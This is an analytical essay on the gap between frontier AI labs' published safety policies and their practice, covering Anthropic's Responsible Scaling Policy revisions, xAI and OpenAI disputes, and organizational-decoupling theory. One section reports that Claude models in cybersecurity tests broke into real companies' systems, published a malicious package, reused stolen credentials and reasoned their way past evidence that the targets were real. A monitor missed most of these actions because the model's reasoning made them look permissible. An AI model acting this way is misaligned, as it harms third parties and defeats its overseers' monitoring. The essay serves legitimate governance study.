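OpenAI might have introduced some of these restrictions anyway to keep criminals from using its product. But the rating evidently made a difference, because OpenAI did not apply the High safeguards to its previous coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, which was not consistent enough to reach the High level. This comparison does not show how well the safeguards work.

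The Astra case concerns training and internal use. In July, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the Hugging Face break-in appeared to put OpenAI's models at the Critical level. OpenAI reached a similar view of Astra in August. It then paused some of the work, as its framework had led outsiders to expect, and extended its monitoring beyond training and evaluation to every use of Astra with tools.

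OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. A company that wanted only to appear safe would probably look for a measure that used less. But the break-in had already given OpenAI a strong reason to act, so the framework was only part of the reason for the monitoring. The framework did not stop a release altogether in either case.

### What the cases establish

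The accusations differ in how clearly the company departed from its policy and in how long the gap lasted.

| Case | Did the company depart from its policy? | How long did it last? | Working test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment pledge | Probably, according to former staff | About ten months | Probably met |
| xAI's publication deadline | Yes | Six months | Weak case, because xAI then published |
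| xAI's limit on lying | Yes, unless coding models were exempt | One model, which xAI kept on the market | Met for that model |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Unknown | A week at most | Not met on public evidence |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed | Unknown | Undecided |
| OpenAI's missing risk tiers | Yes, unless OpenAI assigned them privately | Three releases | Met if the allegation is correct |

Policy-practice decoupling therefore occurs at frontier labs, but not every alleged violation is an example of it. The disputes about OpenAI's framework and Google's evaluations depend on wording and on facts that only the companies have. A court, a regulator or an auditor with access could settle them, but none has yet done so in public.

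Gallagher goes further, finding "a consistent pattern" in which companies set commitments aside when they conflict with releasing a model. These cases cannot support such a general claim, because they are not a fair sample. Former staff revealed the Superalignment case and a watchdog assembled the others, and neither had much reason to publicize a promise that a company kept. Before GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leaders reviewed the cybersecurity results of earlier models and decided that those models were below the High level. If those reviews were sound, OpenAI followed its framework each time, but almost nobody wrote about it.

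The sample is also biased against companies that disclose more. Critics could accuse xAI of breaking its limit because the company had published both the limit and the score. OpenAI itself pointed out the gap in its internal monitoring. A watchdog would have much less evidence against a company with no numerical limits and no safety reports, even if that company's practice were worse.

Many broken promises probably never become public. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, which are more likely to uncover a missing document than a test that staff ran carelessly. Both kept and broken promises go unreported, so nobody can calculate from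 the known cases how often labs follow their policies.

### Sixteen companies and their White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked the same questions about all 16 companies that had signed a set of eight commitments. This avoids choosing only cases that have already caused a scandal. Fifteen of the companies signed in 2023, and Apple signed in 2024. The commitments ranged from testing models before release to protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

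They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored 1 on each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met, and 0 on the others. Two researchers scored each company independently, using information published up to the end of 2024. They agreed in 76% of cases, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the companies' individual scores.)

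These figures measure public disclosure, so an average of 53% does not mean that companies broke 47% of their commitments. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have met commitments without leaving public evidence.

The scores can also overstate how well a company kept its commitments. Companies averaged 92% on the highest-scoring commitment, on marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because those that made no such models received full marks. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues deliberately gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked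 against the commitment.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The members may have kept more of their promises, or they may have larger teams to write about what they do. The forum also publishes guidance that helps members meet such commitments.

OpenAI's result illustrates the difference between disclosure and conduct. It came first overall in a study that covers the year it dissolved its Superalignment team. It failed five indicators, including one on empowering trust and safety teams, which required a company to show that it gave such a team adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI developer, published enough to pass this one.

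## Policies rewritten to fit practice

A company that no longer wants to follow a rule can openly change it instead of ignoring it, as the hypothetical lab Cedar did. Anthropic has done this with its best-known safety promise, which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

Meyer and Rowan's theory does not predict that an organization will rewrite its policy to fit its practice. They expected it to leave its written promise in place, since promising reform means admitting that the present structure is no good. Anthropic made that admission in public. One likely reason is that it could not have hidden a gap between policy and practice for long. The old policy's triggers were fairly specific, staff took the policy seriously, and critics compared its text with the company's releases. Anthropic might have lost more legitimacy by ignoring the policy than by rewriting it.

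### How the promise to pause changed

Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the American government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Its models at the time needed ASL-2 safeguards. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if it could not meet the safeguards for a level, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

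This version made little allowance for competitors. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own. It could imagine loosening the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

GovAI researchers Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that version 2, from October 2024, widened that exception. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) keeps the wording. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. This exception was also in a footnote, while the main text still promised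 to pause training until the required security was in place.

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | What it could do if competitors were less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fell behind its models | Loosen the rules in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | If a model in training needed ASL-3 security that was not ready | Lower its safeguards, while admitting the risk and lobbying for regulation |
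| 3.0, February 2026 | If it had a clear lead, or if all its close competitors had strong safeguards and its own were weaker | Go ahead, with an explanation |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, and it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases | Go ahead, with an explanation |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) splits the old commitments into two groups. Anthropic plans to do some things, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections, whatever its competitors do. The more demanding measures, including security against theft by states, are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if others did not match them, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do or if it has a clear lead.

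Two kinds of document partly replace the pledge. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic is also to produce a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the dangers of its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explaining why the benefits justify those dangers. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

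### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing its policy when it announced version 3.0. Its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The American government had begun to prioritize competitiveness over safety rules. A single company might also be unable to meet the higher standards. For example, the think tank RAND considers the strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

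Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models, as Futurism reported.

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea and later led the rewriting at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required security by then without pausing, possibly for years. He therefore thought that declaring a model had crossed a threshold could badly damage the company, with little benefit to the public, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities".

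Karnofsky does not think Anthropic gave in to this pressure, but outsiders cannot easily check, and he is defending a change he had advocated for about a year. His admission that the safety tests were under pressure is still fairly credible, because a company gains nothing by making it. It also suggests a kind of decoupling that the working test could miss, in which a lab appears to follow a strict rule perfectly because it never finds that a model has triggered it.

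He also writes that he does not believe any frontier company would pause for long because of a policy like this. If he is right, Anthropic changed its policy before its practice diverged from it. By then, it had still received more than two years of credit for a promise it might never have kept.

### The critics' answer

In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another called the change a broken promise that people had based career decisions on. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, though he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

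He also argues that the policy always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is true of version 2 but overstated for version 1, whose emergency exception was far narrower. Both versions let the board amend the policy, so Anthropic was entitled to drop the pledge. But as one critic objected, a company has not really committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

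Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, and they preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow. But they argue that Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on what competitors do, such as committing a minimum number of staff to its safety goals. They also think that a company that blames a lack of collective action should do more to promote regulation.

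Anthropic wrote a second framework to comply with SB 53, so the law did not make its older Responsible Scaling Policy binding. Gallagher describes the second framework as much thinner than the older policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If Anthropic had used the older policy to comply, its promise to pause would have had legal force, at least until the company amended it.

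### Competitor clauses and whether they spread

OpenAI's April 2025 competitor clause is stricter than Anthropic's old footnote in most respects. Anthropic could have loosened its safeguards when a rival was close to having a dangerous model, before any release, and it did not promise to stay more protective than the rival.

Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month allowed for competitors less explicitly. A model reached the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's equally dangerous model could in principle keep Meta's below that level. Anthropic had ruled out this reasoning in its 2023 footnote.

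Anthropic's clause came first and the others followed within six months, which is consistent with imitation. But there is less evidence of copying here than there was for the adoption of frameworks, where Google DeepMind acknowledged the influence of earlier ones and a summit set a deadline. The companies compete with one another and may have reached the same conclusion independently. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested in early 2026 that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

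Competitor clauses can also spread weaker safeguards between companies without imitation. If one company releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards, a second company's written rules may allow it to relax its own, and a third may then cite both. OpenAI's policy requires it to stay more protective than the rival, which limits this chain but does not prevent it.

Version 3.0 is a better test of imitation because it has unusual features, such as separate lists of company plans and industry recommendations. If other labs adopt those features, they are probably copying Anthropic. Karnofsky hopes other labs will adopt them, while Williams and Freund worry that labs will copy the weaker pledge without the Risk Reports and the Roadmap.

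### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in July 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Most of the evidence was public, but five companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, chose their own weights for the indicators and wrote justifications. The institute published the averages and kept the individual grades confidential.

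| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

According to the institute, the top four companies have all weakened their pause pledges, some of them citing their competitors. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse course. These four companies still have the highest grades for safety frameworks, ahead of companies that have no framework.

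The institute also describes how Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause too. All three make their support conditional on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under verifiable terms. None said what would trigger a pause or who would judge it. The leading labs therefore now hold much the same position on pausing.

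Mistral objected to the index, telling Axios that the method penalizes companies that release their model weights, whose customers can build in whatever safety controls they need (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). The complaint is reasonable for some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has no published framework. Axios adds that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, which may have lowered their grades.

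These are good reasons not to give much weight to small differences in the grades. Z.ai's D- and xAI's F, for example, are less than a quarter of a point apart. The same reasons matter less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new texts. Anthropic's texts clearly support it.

### Learning from experience or retreating from competition

Anthropic may have revised its policies because it is learning what a good policy looks like, or because it gives up promises as they become hard to keep. A published change log, the timing of the changes, and how easy the replacement is to check help distinguish these explanations.

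Anthropic documents changes to its safety policy well. Its website lists past versions, with marked-up comparisons for several of them, though not for version 3.0, a complete rewrite that it explained at length elsewhere. However, it used to promise to publish changes before they took effect, and it may now publish them on the same day. A change log is also better evidence that a company isn't hiding changes than that it isn't weakening its commitments, since it can weaken them openly.

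The log also shows the direction of each change. A learning company should sometimes find that its rules were too lax, and Anthropic has tightened some of its own. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and one for helping state weapons programmes in March 2025. Other changes loosened the rules for believable practical reasons. For example, Anthropic extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six because three months left teams too little time to improve their tests.

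In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025) accused the company of abandoning this commitment. Anthropic dropped the promise in March 2025 and activated ASL-3 protections in May. Earlier that month, shortly before the activation, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what ASL-3 security had to prevent. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. This may be right, but narrowing the standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion.

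Version 3.0 came earlier relative to the thresholds that worried Karnofsky. He argues that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal to other companies. An early change is more honest than a sudden exception like xAI's for its coding model, but it also means nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have paused.

Under the replacement policy, outsiders can see whether a Risk Report appears on time and whether Anthropic meets its published goals. They will find it much harder to judge whether Anthropic has made a "strong argument" that a risk is under control, which it now recommends in place of detailed lists of safeguards. Like the vague goals that Meyer and Rowan described, this standard makes a gap between policy and practice hard to show. The promises to delay if Anthropic is ahead or if its competitors are safer are harder still to check, because they depend on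 what Anthropic knows about other companies, and it expects often to lack that information.

Outside review could make up for some of this, but the policy requires it only if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review in other cases. In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) clarified what counts as highly capable. If the overall pace of progress is constant or slowing, a model does not qualify merely because AI has made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may well continue without accelerating, but the narrower reading also makes the review requirement less likely to apply.

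The two explanations, learning and competition, overlap because much of what Anthropic says it learned is that it could not realistically pause while others continued. Several of the smaller revisions look like ordinary learning. The end of the pause pledge is better described as a retreat under competition. Anthropic made that change openly and partly made up for it by disclosing more.

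## Rules that are followed without reaching their goal

Means-ends decoupling occurs when a lab follows its safety policy to the letter but still does little to reduce the danger. An outsider who compares the policy with the lab's conduct, the kind of check that exposed xAI's broken limit on lying, would find no violation.

### Why transparency moves the gap

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argues that means-ends decoupling has become the more common and more consequential kind. Organizations face growing pressure to account for themselves in more areas, from the natural environment to employees' morale. The more closely outsiders monitor a company, the more likely they are to catch it ignoring its own policy, so it has good reason to start carrying the policy out. The policy may still not work. An inspector can easily confirm that every employee took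 a safety course, but not that the course prevented any accidents.

Policy-practice decoupling should therefore be most common where nobody checks, and means-ends decoupling where outsiders check but cannot easily see how an activity relates to its goal. Bromley and Powell expect organizations in the second situation to monitor activities intensively even though the effects of those activities remain unclear. As a result, their internal structures become more complex, they reform themselves constantly, and they often divert resources from their main goals.

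Anthropic's frequent revisions of its safety framework could be an example of constant reform, but they are weak evidence of a gap, because labs learning quickly in a young field would also revise their policies often.

### When strict compliance makes things worse

Wijen (2014) argued in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* that closing one gap can widen the other, using voluntary sustainability standards such as Fairtrade's rules for farmers as an example. In an opaque field, observers struggle to tell what organizations are doing and to identify and measure the effects. Wijen attributes this to complicated chains of cause and effect, varied practices, and conduct that outsiders cannot see.

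Under these conditions, some companies that adopt a standard will only pretend to comply, and others will not know how. Those who run the standard respond by setting detailed, uniform rules, using rewards and inspections, and teaching best practices. Wijen expects these measures to improve compliance. But uniform rules suit some circumstances badly, a narrow rule can move a problem elsewhere, and strict rules may forbid better methods found locally.

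Many standards ban child labour outright, for example. Critics of Fairtrade reported that many small farmers said enforcing the ban could reduce a family's income and so its children's chances of going to school. Wijen suggests that in a very poor region, it might work better to limit children's hours and tasks and require employers to provide schooling. Inspectors would find such a rule harder to check than a ban.

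Wijen suggests three ways to reduce this trade-off: working out a rule's side effects in advance, encouraging companies to care about the goal itself, and pairing a few universal principles with local versions. The paper is theoretical. Its cases illustrate the trade-off but don't measure it, and the studies it cites have mixed findings on whether sustainability standards help at all.

AI safety is opaque in much the same way. Many things besides a model's abilities determine whether it causes harm, labs test in different ways, and outsiders cannot see most of the work. A regulator who wanted to verify compliance might therefore prescribe fixed tests and pass marks. Labs would find it harder to skip a test, but they would have less reason to look for dangers the tests do not cover.

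### From a test score to a release

A safety framework depends on staff inferring from a test score what a model can do, then how much risk that ability creates, and finally whether to release the model. In Microsoft's framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, benchmarks provide an early indication of dangerous abilities. A deeper assessment then rates each ability as low, medium, high or critical risk, and the rating informs decisions about safeguards and deployment.

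Microsoft has sensible rules for choosing the benchmarks. Each benchmark must have enough questions to allow for random variation, the best models should typically score below 70% on it, and it must measure an advanced general ability, such as mathematical reasoning, rather than a particular application. But a model with ordinary general ability and special training in biology could score modestly on such benchmarks and still be very helpful to someone working with dangerous viruses. If staff reserved the deeper assessment for models with high scores, they could follow every rule and still miss that model.

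A model that completes a dangerous task clearly can do it, but one that fails may only have needed better prompts or more time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case, and that people often discover unexpected abilities after release. Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in one run out of 10,000, a lab that tests it 1,000 times has only about a one in ten chance of seeing it. Models that suspect they are being tested also make the results harder to interpret, a concern that METR (2026) raised in reviewing one of Anthropic's risk reports.

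Even an accurate measurement of ability leaves the risk uncertain. Researchers have found that frontier models surpass PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology lab protocols. The danger this creates depends on how many people want to misuse the help, whether they have the materials and practical skill to use it, and how well the safeguards hold. A lab that misjudges any of these could overestimate the risk as easily as underestimate it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats how far capability assessments can inform decisions about risk as an open question. It says that inferring real-world effects is especially difficult when several AI agents interact, because some effects do not come from any single model.

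The release decision can go wrong even when staff have relevant evidence, as Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. It had trained two versions of its Claude Mythos 5 model, one of them with early versions of exercises that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of getting around it. Anthropic left these exercises out of the other version's training, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy, and also penalized that version for asking unnecessary clarifying questions.

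The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, which look for harmful or unintended behaviour. But the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable, which was a clear commercial advantage, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. Nothing in its account suggests that the choice broke a rule.

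### Safety tests that broke into real companies

Anthropic runs cybersecurity tests before release to design suitable safeguards. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. An outside firm, Irregular, built some of them. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs.

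Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, describes three incidents in which Claude models entered real organizations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August. In every case, the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in Irregular's test environment had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

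| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognized that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, then used credentials from one of the 15 systems that ran it to enter a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated and continued |
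| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

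Anthropic now describes two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal of its own or tried to hide what it was doing.

### Accident or means-ends decoupling

The break-ins themselves were an accident, not a case of means-ends decoupling, which requires that people follow the rule. Here they did not, because the test environment should have been sealed, and neither company knew that it was open. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environment had been isolated as intended.

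The fault seems to have gone unnoticed for a long time, since the earliest incident dates from January. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario in which the name of an invented company matched a real web domain. But Anthropic says that each of the three incidents it first reported involved a different scenario, so a badly chosen name cannot be the whole explanation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, and that a major security drive that spring had overlooked tests run by third parties. This looks more like carelessness than a rule kept for show, because isolating a dangerous test has an obvious practical purpose.

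Anthropic's audits of its models before release are a better candidate for means-ends decoupling. Anthropic carried out the audits, but they did not reveal that the models could behave this badly. Its staff had never tested the models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. If the test environment had been properly sealed, the companies would have been safe, but Anthropic might not have learned how far its models would go.

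One of Anthropic's monitoring systems had a similar weakness. When researchers ran it on the Mythos 5 transcript afterwards, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning made them look permissible. When they removed that reasoning, the rate rose to about 50%. Staff could have used this monitor as intended and still missed the incident.

The audits had, however, already found milder forms of both faults, and Anthropic has since added tests for the conditions they missed. In a simulated exercise of this kind, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only when they correctly described the situation as fake. Their lower rates are encouraging but may not predict what the models would do on the real internet.

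These events are therefore best described as an accident that exposed a means-ends gap. One serious failure does not show that the gap is lasting. If the new tests also failed to predict the next severe incident, the case for decoupling would be much stronger. This judgement relies mainly on Anthropic's own account, though the September assessment is more critical of the company than the July one. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript so others can check its analysis.

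The repairs involve the kind of trade-off Wijen describes. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to block internet access by default, verify this before every evaluation, specify what is out of bounds and monitor each run as it happens. These rules are clear and easy to check. But Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* points out that real attackers use the internet, so a sealed test can be less realistic. A test whose prompt lists every forbidden system also shows less about what a model will do for a careless user who lists none. Anthropic still allows tests that need the internet, provided it can reliably stop a run that goes out of bounds.

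Time pressure makes careful checking harder. According to Irregular, labs typically want results from at least thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours. The incidents were also hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are already full of suspicious activity. The faulty test affected several of Irregular's customers, so a shared evaluator can pass the same undetected flaw to more than one lab.

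### Whether more governance can mean less control

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) suggests that adding committees and procedures in response to such failures can backfire. Its hypothesis is that growing regulation of complex AI systems may give organizations more visible governance but less actual control over what the systems do. Legal, compliance, ethics and technical departments each get part of the authority, so nobody clearly has the power to intervene. New committees make governance look stronger but have no veto. Outside suppliers control systems that the organization must answer for, and decisions stall.

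This is a conceptual paper with no data, and Frimpong does not claim the effect occurs everywhere. The paper mainly concerns banks, hospitals, insurers and public agencies, which often buy their AI from others. Frontier labs build their own models, so they should be less exposed to the problem with suppliers. The cybersecurity tests are a partial exception, because Anthropic was responsible for models running in an environment that another company had built. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

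But Anthropic concluded that it had too few layers of protection. It has since added an automatic system that blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a system can act within seconds, while another committee might take days to agree, so the hypothesis is more plausible for layers of approval than for technical safeguards. Researchers could test it by measuring how long a lab takes to stop a dangerous run before and after it adds an oversight body.

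### Whether both gaps are decoupling

Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object to using the word "decoupling" for both kinds of gap. Meyer and Rowan's theory concerns what structures mean to people and how organizations keep their legitimacy. Means-ends decoupling comes from a different tradition, which treats goals as objective facts and asks whether an organization's methods achieve them. Haack and Schoeneborn argue that the two rest on incompatible assumptions. In the tradition that Meyer and Rowan drew on, people often discover their goals through the means they have, so there is no fixed goal from which the means could be decoupled.

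The argument about shifting goals is less convincing for severe AI risks than for sustainability. People disagree about what a fair wage is or how much forest to protect, but hardly anyone disputes that mass-casualty attacks should be prevented. People do disagree about how much risk to accept and how to measure it.

The objection is still a useful warning about evidence. Critics who show that a safety test is inaccurate have found a technical problem that better measurement might fix, but they have not shown that the lab adopted the test for appearances or that anyone there would object to a better one.

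Haack and Schoeneborn also find Wijen's trade-off between strict compliance and results too static. Companies and their critics can renegotiate goals and methods over time, and a company that promises more than it does may later feel bound to deliver. This weakens the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable.

### How some companies narrowed the gap

*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) found that some companies do much better than others at making social and environmental programmes work under similar pressure. It studied four multinationals, of which two were mining companies, one was a water utility and one sold tobacco. The study draws on 81 interviews with managers and a few outside advisers, and on 70 documents such as reports and newspaper articles. The researchers first checked that all four companies ranked the pressures on them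 in the same order, with regulation first and peers last. They then looked at programmes the companies had clearly carried out, and assessed whether managers and the intended beneficiaries thought these had worked.

One mining company and the water utility had a small gap between means and ends. They investigated conditions at each location and adapted their programmes to them, which Athanasopoulou and colleagues call an experimental approach. The other mining company and the tobacco company had a large gap. They collected information across the whole business and used it to standardize what they did.

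Four companies are too few to establish that experimenting caused the better results, and a company whose programmes are going well may find it easier to experiment. The beneficiaries' views came from documents, including statements by campaign groups on their behalf. But the contrast between two companies in the same industry makes it less likely that industry alone explains the results.

The lesson is hard to apply to AI labs, because a lab can't wait for catastrophes and adjust its safeguards after each one. It can learn from near misses and smaller incidents, as Anthropic did when it built new tests around the break-ins. But Athanasopoulou and colleagues warn that outsiders find experimentation harder to evaluate than consistency. A lab that keeps changing its tests may be learning, or it may be dropping the tests its models fail. Running the old and new tests side by side for a few releases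 would make it easier to tell which.

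## Whether the gaps are deliberate

When a lab breaks its own safety policy, its leaders may have adopted the policy for show. They may instead have intended to follow it but given way to other pressures, such as a launch date. Or perhaps nobody made sure that the people doing the work followed it.

Alder, the hypothetical lab that kept testing its models after release, could fit any of these explanations, because its six release dates would look the same from outside in each case. Minutes might show that its leaders agreed from the start never to delay a launch for a test, which would mean they adopted the rule for show. If they wanted the tests but gave in whenever a rival announced a model, the cause was competition. If release managers and safety staff each assumed the other was handling the matter, the cause was disorganization.

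Whether a gap is deliberate matters for blame. Meyer and Rowan held that ceremony need not be fraud. Leaders who never meant to keep a promise deceive people in a way that leaders who meant it and later broke it do not. Carelessness is less dishonest than either kind of broken promise, but it can be just as dangerous.

The right remedy also depends on whether the gap is deliberate. A fine gives a lab that is faking compliance a reason to stop, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the test in a disorganized lab. Clearer responsibilities would help the disorganized lab but do little if leaders don't want the test. If leaders want it but fear falling behind their rivals, a rule that binds every competitor may work best.

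A gap can also become deliberate over time. Leaders may adopt a policy sincerely, later learn that staff ignore it, and still keep it on the website.

### Faking it or muddling through

Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, asked why companies under the same pressure respond differently. They studied 17 multinationals in seven industries, all of which had adopted policies on corporate social responsibility, such as ethical codes. They matched the companies in pairs and threes by industry, size and geographic reach, with each group containing a company that consistently carried out its policies and at least one that did not. Between 2005 and 2007 they held 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outsiders, including campaign groups, regulators and unions.

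They then looked for combinations of four conditions: whether companies in the industry could easily hide inaction, whether outsiders agreed on what they expected, whether a company's managers agreed on its responsibilities, and whether those managers saw the policies as a business opportunity or as a way to reduce risk. To judge how easily companies could hide inaction, they compared outsiders' ratings with those of an agency that had better data. Where the outsiders' ratings were much more generous, inaction was easier to hide.

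Three companies, in food, energy and mining, were faking it. They could hide inaction, and their managers disagreed about the company's responsibilities and saw the policies mainly as a way to reduce risk. All three put the unit responsible for the policies in communications or corporate relations. Not everyone at these companies was faking. The mining company's head of compliance wanted colleagues to care more about safety, but they considered only the financial results.

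Two technology companies and a chemicals company were muddling through. Outsiders wanted different things from them, their managers disagreed with one another, and local units largely decided what to do. Crilly and colleagues found little sign that head office meant to deceive anyone. A campaigner who had visited one company's factories in China thought head office knew too little about conditions there. The three companies only partly carried out their policies, even though their industries made this hard to hide.

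The chance to hide is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for decoupling. Another food company had just as much room to hide as the one that was faking, but it saw its policies as opportunities and carried them out. Three other companies carried out theirs because their managers agreed on what the company owed society, regardless of what outsiders thought.

The two routes to decoupling account for only a little over half of the decoupling in the sample, and interviews at one point in time cannot establish causes. Some gaps may also be delays. One bank adopted its policy after the others and had not fully carried it out, but its ratings later improved.

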